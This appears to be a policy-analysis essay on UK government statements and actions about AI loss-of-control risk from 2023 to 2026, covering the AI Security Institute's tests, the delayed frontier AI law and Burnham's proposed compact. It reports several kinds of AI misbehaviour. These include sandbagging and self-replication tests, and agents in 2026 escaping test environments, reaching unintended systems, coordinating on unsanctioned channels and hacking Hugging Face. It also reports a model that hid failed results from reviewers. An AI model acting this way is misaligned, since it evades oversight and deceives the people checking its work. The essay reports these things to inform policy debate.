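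The AI Security Institute now puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, three times the size of the Challenge Fund. The figure covers all its grants, so the share for alignment may be lower. In January 2025 ministers accepted Matt Clifford's advice to increase grant funding for outside safety researchers, and they kept that commitment, though they had not named an amount.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

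In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first general account of its results. The report is based on two years of tests on more than 30 systems, mainly language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Researchers normally gave each model every task ten times and measured how often it succeeded. They left out the names of models and companies to show the general trend without ranking developers.

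Several of the measures concern autonomy, the ability of a system to work without human help.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% on average in 2025 |
| Length of hacking task that models can complete alone | Under ten minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |
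| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models in summer 2025 |

The last row is the main basis for the AI Security Institute's finding that some of the capabilities AI would need to evade human control were improving. The score comes from 11 of the Institute's 20 published tasks. These were simplified versions of real-world tasks, which a model would also have to complete in a long sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at the early steps and struggled with the later ones, and the Institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

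Researchers also studied sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to seem less capable. This matters to the whole programme because the Institute has to be able to trust its test scores. Some models could sandbag when researchers told them to. To find out whether any did so unprompted, the Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied largely on what models wrote as they worked, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

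Judged by the two conditions of 2023, capability had risen quickly from the only early signs officials found that year, but there was no evidence yet of the disposition, except where researchers had asked for it. These results are already old, because they cover no model released after October 2025. By November 2026, MPs were discussing AI agents that had broken out of test environments.

The Institute also published evidence that people were voluntarily handing more decisions to AI systems, which is the passive route to loss of control, though it classed this as a societal impact. Its researchers examined more than 1,000 public software tools that let AI systems act in finance. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let the systems take actions such as transferring assets, whereas earlier ones had only let them read and analyse data.

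Ministers publicised the findings without dwelling on loss of control. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the report showed "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". The Institute's report described experts' concern over loss of control in almost the same words as the cautious answer Narayan had given MPs the day before its publication. Whoever drafted his answer probably took the wording from the Institute's scientists, so the Institute was supplying the government's language on this risk as well as its evidence.

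Its findings do not seem to have changed which risks the department considered most serious. At the end of the year to March 2026, DSIT listed ten principal risks, which it described as the most significant challenges to its work, to society and to the economy. They include a research university closing suddenly, public websites going down and a shortage of digital skills, but not losing control of AI. The omission is only weak evidence of neglect, because a departmental register deals mostly with threats to the department's plans and DSIT had a separate unit for monitoring AI risks.

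### Preparing for an incident

The government also commissioned advice on what to do if prevention failed. RAND Europe, part of an American research organisation that had worked with the Taskforce, published its study of emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents on 30 July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, its main recommendations were these:

- Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on the signs by which they would recognise it.
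- Developers should decide in advance how to raise the alarm, and should have measures ready to limit the damage.
- Governments should consider making companies report incidents, and should protect employees who disclose them.
- Everyone involved should give priority to safety and alignment, and governments should encourage a strong culture of safety.

The study suggests that Labour still believed in the danger, because a government has little reason to plan for an emergency it has dismissed. But commissioning a report takes little effort, so what ministers did with the advice matters more. They could follow some of it just by having officials meet companies, but they needed a law to make reporting compulsory.

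In March 2026 an MP asked how the Institute would learn of incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described an arrangement that relied on voluntary information-sharing. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and poor protection for whistleblowers. RAND had raised both gaps more than a year earlier.

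### Access to the models

The Institute could do little of this research without access to models. In 2023 three companies made vague promises of early or priority access. By March 2026, according to DSIT, the Institute had access agreements with all the major frontier developers. When peers asked about this in June 2026, a minister said that developers respected the Institute and "that is why it has early access".

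The AI Security Institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, thought the Institute had been highly effective but warned that this lack of power threatened its way of working. Anthropic had shown the weakness that autumn by declining to submit its latest model. Even when companies cooperated, the Institute wrote, it often could not train the models further itself, so it might be underestimating what they could do.

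Compulsory access was one of the things that Labour's law was supposed to provide.

### A promise and its delays

Sunak had not promised such a law. After the King's Speech of November 2023, the chair of a Commons committee asked Michelle Donelan whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. She said "No" and pointed to how much Britain was spending on AI safety.

Labour went further in its manifesto of June 2024, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July reaffirmed the plan. In October, Clark (2024) told MPs in another *Artificial Intelligence* answer that ministers would also make the Institute a statutory body. In November, Kyle told peers that companies would have to submit models for testing before release. In January 2025, ministers repeated the promise about the Institute in their response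 to the Action Plan and said they would consult on legislation.

Reports that the promised law would be delayed first appeared in February, the month the Institute was renamed. On 25 March an MP asked about giving the Institute regulatory powers, such as oversight of frontier models and enforcement. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 31 March that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems. She added that it was still refining its proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course".

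In June, according to the House of Lords Library, the Guardian reported that ministers had dropped plans for a short AI bill in the session that began in 2024 and intended to introduce a more comprehensive bill in the next session.

By July ministers were talking about a different kind of regulation. An MP asked whether the government would give the Institute statutory powers. Clark's reply, headed *AI Security Institute*, began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". She then said most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", by existing regulators in fields such as medicine or finance. That may be sensible for most systems, but the manifesto promise concerned the few most powerful ones. A general-purpose model has no single point of use, and a model could escape control inside the company that built it, before anyone had used it.

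Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as Technology Secretary, gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, she accepted that AI safety needed legislation but would not commit to an AI bill. She was thinking more about "specific areas" in which the government might have to act than about one bill covering everything.

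### Whether a law had appeared by December 2026

No dedicated bill on frontier AI had appeared a year later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2 December 2026) reported that ministers would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common international safeguards before introducing a law at home.

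Four days later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, went on the BBC to reject calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) quotes his view of such a law in its headline.

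Parliament did act in the "specific areas" that Kendall preferred. DSIT reported measures against AI-made child sexual abuse images and intimate deepfakes, and steps to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. These measures all deal with misuse or harm to users, and none would let an official inspect a frontier model that might evade control.

The nearest thing to the promised law was a proposed addition to a bill on cyber security. In November 2025 ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security standards for essential services and their suppliers. A minister explained in a debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the bill covered data centres because of the cyber risks they face. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause that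 would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

On paper, that comes close to the compulsion Kyle had described in 2024. It is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's remarks seven weeks later, unless ministers wanted a reserve power without making tests routine. They may also have disagreed with each other. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go. In November, the committee still counted the lack of statutory powers over access among its ten gaps.

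Ministers had also promised to make the Institute a statutory body, but had produced no bill to do so. When Andy Burnham reorganised Whitehall in July 2026, his government moved the Institute from DSIT to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The move brought it closer to the Prime Minister, but a later government could move it again or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

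### Why the law did not come

One explanation for the delay of February 2025 is that ministers wanted to align with Washington. Most of "the handful" of companies the manifesto referred to were American, so the law would mainly have regulated American businesses, a month after Donald Trump took office. Kyle left the law out of his Munich speech, a few days after JD Vance's attack on regulation in Paris. But Labour had already governed for six months while Joe Biden was President without publishing a bill or a consultation. Trump's return therefore cannot explain the whole delay, though six months is a short time to write a new kind of law, so the lack of a bill by then does not prove that ministers lacked the will.

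Reynolds made a related argument in 2026. He worried that American companies could withhold new models from Britain, whatever their own government thought. British firms would then lose useful products, and the Institute might lose the early access that companies give it as a favour. The argument has some force because a country that builds few frontier models has little to bargain with, but it was just as true in June 2024, when Labour wrote its manifesto.

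Growth is a weak explanation for why ministers dropped the promised law, because they had also used growth to argue for it. Kyle said in July 2024 that the law would end uncertainty for business, and Clark said that October that "regulatory clarity" would help firms to adopt AI. A year later the same government gave the economic benefits of AI as a reason for leaving most of it to existing regulators. The government wanted growth throughout, so something must have changed its mind about whether regulation would help. Pressure from Washington may have contributed, as may the hope of investment from the companies that the law would have covered.

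The dispute over copyright made any AI bill harder to pass. Writers, musicians and film-makers objected to plans that would have let companies train models on their work without permission, and peers fought the government over the plans during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which became law in June 2025. Any bill with "AI" in its title would have given opponents another chance to press for amendments. Ministers therefore had good reason to avoid a bill in the spring and summer of 2025. But the dispute explains little about the autumn of 2024, and it would not have stopped ministers from publishing a consultation limited to frontier models.

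The wish for a wider bill is the reason that has held up least well. In June 2025 it was the explanation for dropping the short bill, but by December Kendall did not want a wide bill either. Some campaigners had good arguments for a wide bill, since a law covering only the largest developers would have done nothing about biased or faulty systems elsewhere. But once ministers decided against the wide bill, they could have gone back to the short one. Kendall's "specific areas" might have included frontier models, but ministers chose others.

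Ministers kept putting off the law, for reasons that changed from one year to the next. It seems more likely than not that by some point in 2025 they no longer wanted it enough to accept any serious drawbacks, so each new difficulty was enough to delay it. But they may simply have met one obstacle after another.

Labour ended up close to Sunak's 2023 position, with a well-funded institute, voluntary access and no binding rules. This was a major retreat from its own manifesto, but not from the Conservatives' position on the law. The table uses Sunak's period as the baseline and notes where a comparison with Labour's promises would give a different answer.

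| Area | Under Sunak | After February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The Prime Minister warned that humanity could lose control of AI, and called it unlikely | Kyle called the outcome catastrophic in one speech, but ministers mostly talked about growth and crime until Burnham took up the subject in November 2026 | Shrank, then recovered |
| Research | Loss of control was one of four areas for testing, and the Institute did some work on bias | The Institute expanded its work on autonomy, control and alignment, and ministers ruled out bias | Grew on control, shrank on bias |
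| Money | £100 million for the Taskforce, or about £20–50 million a year | £240 million over four years, or about £60 million a year | Grew in cash terms |
| Testing access | Three companies made vague promises | The Institute had agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 models, but companies could still refuse | Grew, with no legal right behind it |
| Law | Ministers planned no bill | Ministers had introduced no dedicated bill by December 2026, though they had proposed a clause on AI companies in a cyber-security bill | Held against Sunak's record, shrank against Labour's promise |

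## Whether official warnings follow the evidence or the politics

Ministers said more about losing control of AI in 2023, less from July 2024 and more again in 2026. Each change has several possible explanations, because technical news and political events tended to come in the same months. Comparing the three periods tests these explanations better than studying each change separately, since an explanation that fits one period may not fit another.

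### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When ministers should warn more | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers respond to evidence | Soon after new findings or incidents, whoever is in office | Ministers go quiet while the findings get more worrying |
| Companies and their allies set the agenda | After leading developers call for action | Ministers impose rules that the developers oppose |
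| Ministers want to raise Britain's standing | Before Britain hosts or chairs something | Ministers take costly measures at home that win no credit abroad |
| Ministers put growth first | When a warning is unlikely to deter investors | Ministers give up investment for the sake of safety |
| Britain follows Washington | After the White House changes its tone | Britain changes first |
| Prime ministers differ | When a new one takes office | The language changes while the same person is in office |

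These predictions are weaker than real forecasts because anyone writing them in December 2026 already knows what happened. Several of the explanations could also be true at once. It helps to divide the evidence into measurements, such as the share of test tasks a model completes, and incidents, which a minister can describe to the public without explaining a graph.

### From MI5's warning to the spring of 2026

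Warnings resumed from outside the cabinet on 16 October 2025, when the head of MI5 gave his annual speech on threats to Britain while Keir Starmer's ministers were still talking mainly about growth. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) described a near-record volume of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from hostile states. After giving examples of how terrorists and states already used AI, he said that MI5 also had to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The Independent reported that he denied "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and acknowledged the risk of scaremongering.

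McCallum cited no new test result in these passages, and the incidents that later worried ministers had not yet happened, so his speech is weak support for the idea that new evidence prompts warnings. It does suggest that security officials had kept working on the danger while ministers said little about it, and that they felt free to mention it publicly even when the American administration disliked talk of AI safety.

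That December Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs that many experts took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In January peers debated superintelligent AI, and a minister pointed them to the Institute's research.

Ministers were still giving much the same answers in the spring of 2026. In February an MP asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied on 5 March that models might behave in unforeseen ways and repeated that many experts took the possibility seriously. In May, according to Westminster Brief, Narayan described the government's policy as building up the Institute, developing an industry that checks AI systems, and regulating AI "at the point of use". An MP then brought up warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats.

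By then the Institute's measurements had become much more worrying. It had earlier found that the length of the cyber-security tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). At that rate the length grows more than fivefold in a year, rather than almost tripling. Ministers' language barely changed, which suggests that evidence of faster progress was not enough to change it, though they may have needed time to absorb the results, some of which the Institute published only in May.

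### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister and gave Narayan, now Minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. That month, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

At first the government defended its existing system of voluntary testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (6 August 2026) reports that Narayan stood by this system but declined to rule out a law. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what companies had to report when something went wrong.

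Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute itself had reported. In each, people had given an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. Across the cases, agents did things that their operators had not anticipated:

- They got around technical controls, in one case by using an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment.
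- They reached real-world systems that their operators had not meant them to reach.
- They opened their own channels to coordinate with other agents, in one case with hundreds taking part over several days.
- Some tried to get people to take actions that the operators had not intended.

Narayan also gave reasons for calm. All the incidents arose in testing or development, and developers had sometimes reduced the safeguards on purpose. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. In other cases developers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models continued to act as if this were true after they reached the real internet. He wrote that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". But he added that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber-security standards, so ordinary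 defences had not been enough to keep the agents out.

Officials had said in 2023 that a system would need both the capability and the disposition to escape control. The summer's incidents were strong new evidence of capability but weaker evidence of disposition, because the agents were working on tasks that people had set, and Narayan reported no sign that they wanted to be free of oversight for its own sake. Still, officials had also warned that a system might resist interference because doing so helped it reach a goal, and an agent that gets around a control to finish its task is a small example.

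The government's response was mostly about resilience. Ministers had committed £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one to address AI and biological threats and the other to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. In 2025, RAND Europe had recommended preparing for such emergencies. Narayan warned in his statement of a significant risk to public safety if capabilities advanced faster than the means to control them, though he did not use the phrase "loss of control".

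### The campaign for a ban

Some parliamentarians wanted much more. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. On 11 September the campaign group ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking Burnham to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists signatories from several parties, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

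The government said the bill was not the right approach. But it then did something like what the letter's second request described. Burnham told his party conference that month that AI would take "centre stage" in the G20 presidency and that he wanted a new global code. This is only slight evidence of the campaign's influence, because the government needed a theme for the presidency anyway and had many other reasons to choose AI. Breese mentions the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to "act responsibly", and reports of agents attacking government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada.

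Ministers had another chance to endorse human control that month. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported on 22 September that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Ten weeks later Burnham presented the same principle as a British initiative. A government that mainly wanted credit would behave like this, but ministers may have held back because the declaration also called for mandatory steps before companies release models.

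Members of the business committee were also pressing for clarity, and on 16 September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the government about its approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any or ruling any out.

### The October speech and measures

Narayan (2026) went further on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying that people had to build "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge". He said the public had recently heard extraordinary predictions from AI companies and their employees, and that government had to take these seriously. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

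He compared the situation with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little until the government created an inspectorate of four in 1833. He wanted to show that expert institutions matter as much as laws. The comparison also weakens his argument, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce, while the AI Security Institute has expertise but no law on frontier models to enforce.

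The measures announced that day were early steps. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. They would also "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Officials were still working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

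Officials wrote that the strengthened bill might cover "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Five weeks earlier, the government had described incidents without using that term. It was now considering legal protections against the risk, though these were for hospitals, utilities and other essential services.

Warnings came from elsewhere in the same week. On 13 October the head of MI5 said that terrorists were already using AI to improve their ability to attack, and announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026). That day Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned representatives of four AI companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry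 into AI security risks* (2026) quotes Byrne's view that companies must not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control".

### The Institute's letter

In late November a cyber-attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said that investigations were continuing, but that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

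On 29 November the AI Security Institute's director and director of research wrote to Burnham about a different danger, recursive self-improvement. The Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains how it could come about. AI agents already write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. More capable systems can do more of this research, and the research produces more capable systems. The process becomes recursive self-improvement if it no longer needs people. For now, people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the Institute saw reasons why progress might slow as well as speed up.

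The process could weaken human control even if nobody intended harm. As AI systems do more of the work to build their successors, a misaligned system could pass on its faults, and people would have less time to notice them.

de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, told the Prime Minister that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their main judgement, which they called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way.

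Some of their evidence came from the companies. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that Anthropic said AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The Institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. Hiding failures differs from the sandbagging the Institute had looked for a year earlier, but it also makes test results harder to trust.

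The Institute's judgement was stronger than anything officials had published in 2023, when government scientists said only that they could not rule out an existential threat. In 2026 the Institute's directors said what they believed would happen if nothing changed, though they gave no probability and said "could", not "will". Their point about late evidence is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes the warning hard to test, because a lack of clear evidence would fit both a false alarm and the months before a real acceleration.

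### Burnham's response

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, on 30 November. He had asked the Institute to publish its letter that afternoon. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that nations should unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted urgent international agreement on four guardrails:

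- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency, which ends with a leaders' summit in the city in November 2027. The Institute would publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, and offer its expertise to other countries. At home, Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI to unlock its opportunities and manage it safely. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The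 published total does not show how much will go to the Institute.

Burnham was more alarmed than Rishi Sunak, who told people in October 2023 not to lose sleep over the danger. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham read out the Institute's main judgement to MPs, including the words "highly uncertain". He also said it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, but his prepared line about the tipping point included no such qualification.

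Burnham also discussed the misuse of AI together with the loss of control over it. The attack on the pensions department was probably a case of misuse, and he presented no evidence that a system had escaped anyone's control. The attack made his warning feel urgent but didn't make it more likely to be true. The practical advice that followed was also about ordinary security, with Narayan suggesting two days later that people open a second bank account in case an attack shut down the first.

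### Doubts that rules will follow

Barker (2026) wrote in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that if Burnham's first four months in office were any guide, "his timeline could shift dramatically". Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the summit in November 2027, but he did not set an earlier deadline for the compact.

The four guardrails also leave gaps. Independent checks and prompt reporting correspond to two of the ten weaknesses the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified twelve days earlier. The committee also wanted a power to restrict or halt deployment, and better controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release. Internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside a company and might be well advanced before any release. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and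 offered them the Institute's help with evaluations, which leaves the decision with the companies.

The committee also favoured an international convention, but as one of five approaches, alongside laws aimed at known risks and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It thought each had limitations if pursued alone. Ministers had so far been more certain about international agreement than about a domestic law, and in early December the Business Secretary rejected calls for compulsory independent testing.

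Narayan had already given critics reason to doubt that he wanted a law. At the Labour conference in September he argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from its owners, but the state does not forbid the training. Even a real ban on building superintelligence in Britain would not protect the country from systems built in California or China.

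Other critics wanted a different kind of rule. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, though it had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The committee was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026) accused Starmer of giving in to pressure from big technology companies and asked Burnham for a law that protects human rights. Even a fully successful compact on keeping humans in control might not address these complaints.

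### The three periods compared

| | 2023 | July 2024 to February 2025 | October 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Sunak | Starmer | Starmer, then Burnham from July 2026 |
| New technical evidence | GPT-4 was far better than its predecessor, but officials found only early signs of the abilities needed to escape control | Models improved quickly on tests of autonomy | Cyber abilities grew faster, agents broke out of tests, and AI did more AI research |
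| Political pressure | Scientists and company heads warned of extinction, and Sunak wanted a role for Britain after Brexit | Labour had promised growth with little public money, and Trump returned to office | Parliamentarians and company heads called for action, and Britain was about to chair the G20 |
| What ministers said | Humanity could lose control of AI, in the most unlikely cases | Very little, apart from Kyle's warning in Munich | Many experts took the risk seriously, and later the world was near a tipping point |
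| What ministers did | Created the Taskforce and the Institute, and held a summit | Kept the Institute, renamed it and delayed the promised law | Put more money into defences, planned for agent incidents and proposed an international compact |

The view that official warnings follow the evidence has most trouble explaining Starmer's first months in office. Ministers said less about losing control even as the Institute measured models getting better at working without human help. Defenders can reply that nothing had gone visibly wrong. That is fair, but it implies that ministers respond more to incidents and well-known people's warnings than to measurements. The spring of 2026 also fits this account, since ministers kept giving the same answers while the Institute measured faster improvement.

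The idea that official warnings follow the evidence fits 2026, when ministers returned to the warning, much better than 2023, when Sunak took it up. In 2023 the official estimate of the risk had hardly changed when ministers began to warn about it. By November 2026 the Institute had three years of its own testing to draw on, its published judgement had become stronger, and AI agents had broken out of real tests.

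### Which causes can be separated

The White House did not start Britain's return to these warnings, since it reached its voluntary accord with leading AI companies only at the end of September 2026, three weeks after Narayan's statement on the incidents and almost a year after McCallum's speech. The accord may still have encouraged British ministers to speak more boldly in October and November, because they no longer had to fear that talk of AI safety would annoy the Americans.

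The change of Prime Minister cannot fully explain the shift either, because the language moved from a statement full of caveats in September to a warning of a tipping point in November, with Burnham in Downing Street and Narayan as his minister throughout. Burnham's arrival and the Hugging Face attack both came in July, so nobody can tell from the dates whether Starmer would have responded to the summer's incidents in the same way. Narayan's answers in March and May under Starmer were much milder than his speech in October under Burnham. Since he served both men, a change of minister cannot explain that difference, but a change in his instructions might.

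The G20 presidency explains the form of Burnham's response better than its content. In September, two months before the Institute wrote to him, he had promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency, so the letter did not give him the idea. He also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and a cabinet committee takes longer than a day to arrange. The letter probably supplied the evidence and the sharpest point for an announcement already in preparation. A government looking only for a theme could have chosen jobs or medicine, which would have frightened fewer people. But as in 2023, Britain was about to host other countries when its Prime Minister gave his strongest warning, and he asked for an international agreement before any law at home.

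Keeping the Institute mattered because without it ministers would have had to rely almost entirely on what companies told them. But having the Institute was not enough to change what ministers said, since their answers stayed the same that spring. The Institute is also not completely independent. It is part of the government, the Prime Minister decided when the public would see its letter, and it may get more money when people worry about the danger it studies. But the same ties and incentives existed in the spring, so they do not explain why the warning came in November.

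The influence of evidence is hardest to separate from the influence of companies. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis supported him. Ministers who then warned about the pace of AI agreed with the largest developers and ran little risk of driving away their investment, so company influence and the pursuit of growth could both explain the warnings. But only the companies know how much of their research AI now does, so their figures are part of the best evidence on recursive self-improvement, while their calls for action are also political pressure. The Institute's tests of cyber tasks and its record of its own incident are more independent, but they measure what agents can do, not how close a company is to handing its research over to them.
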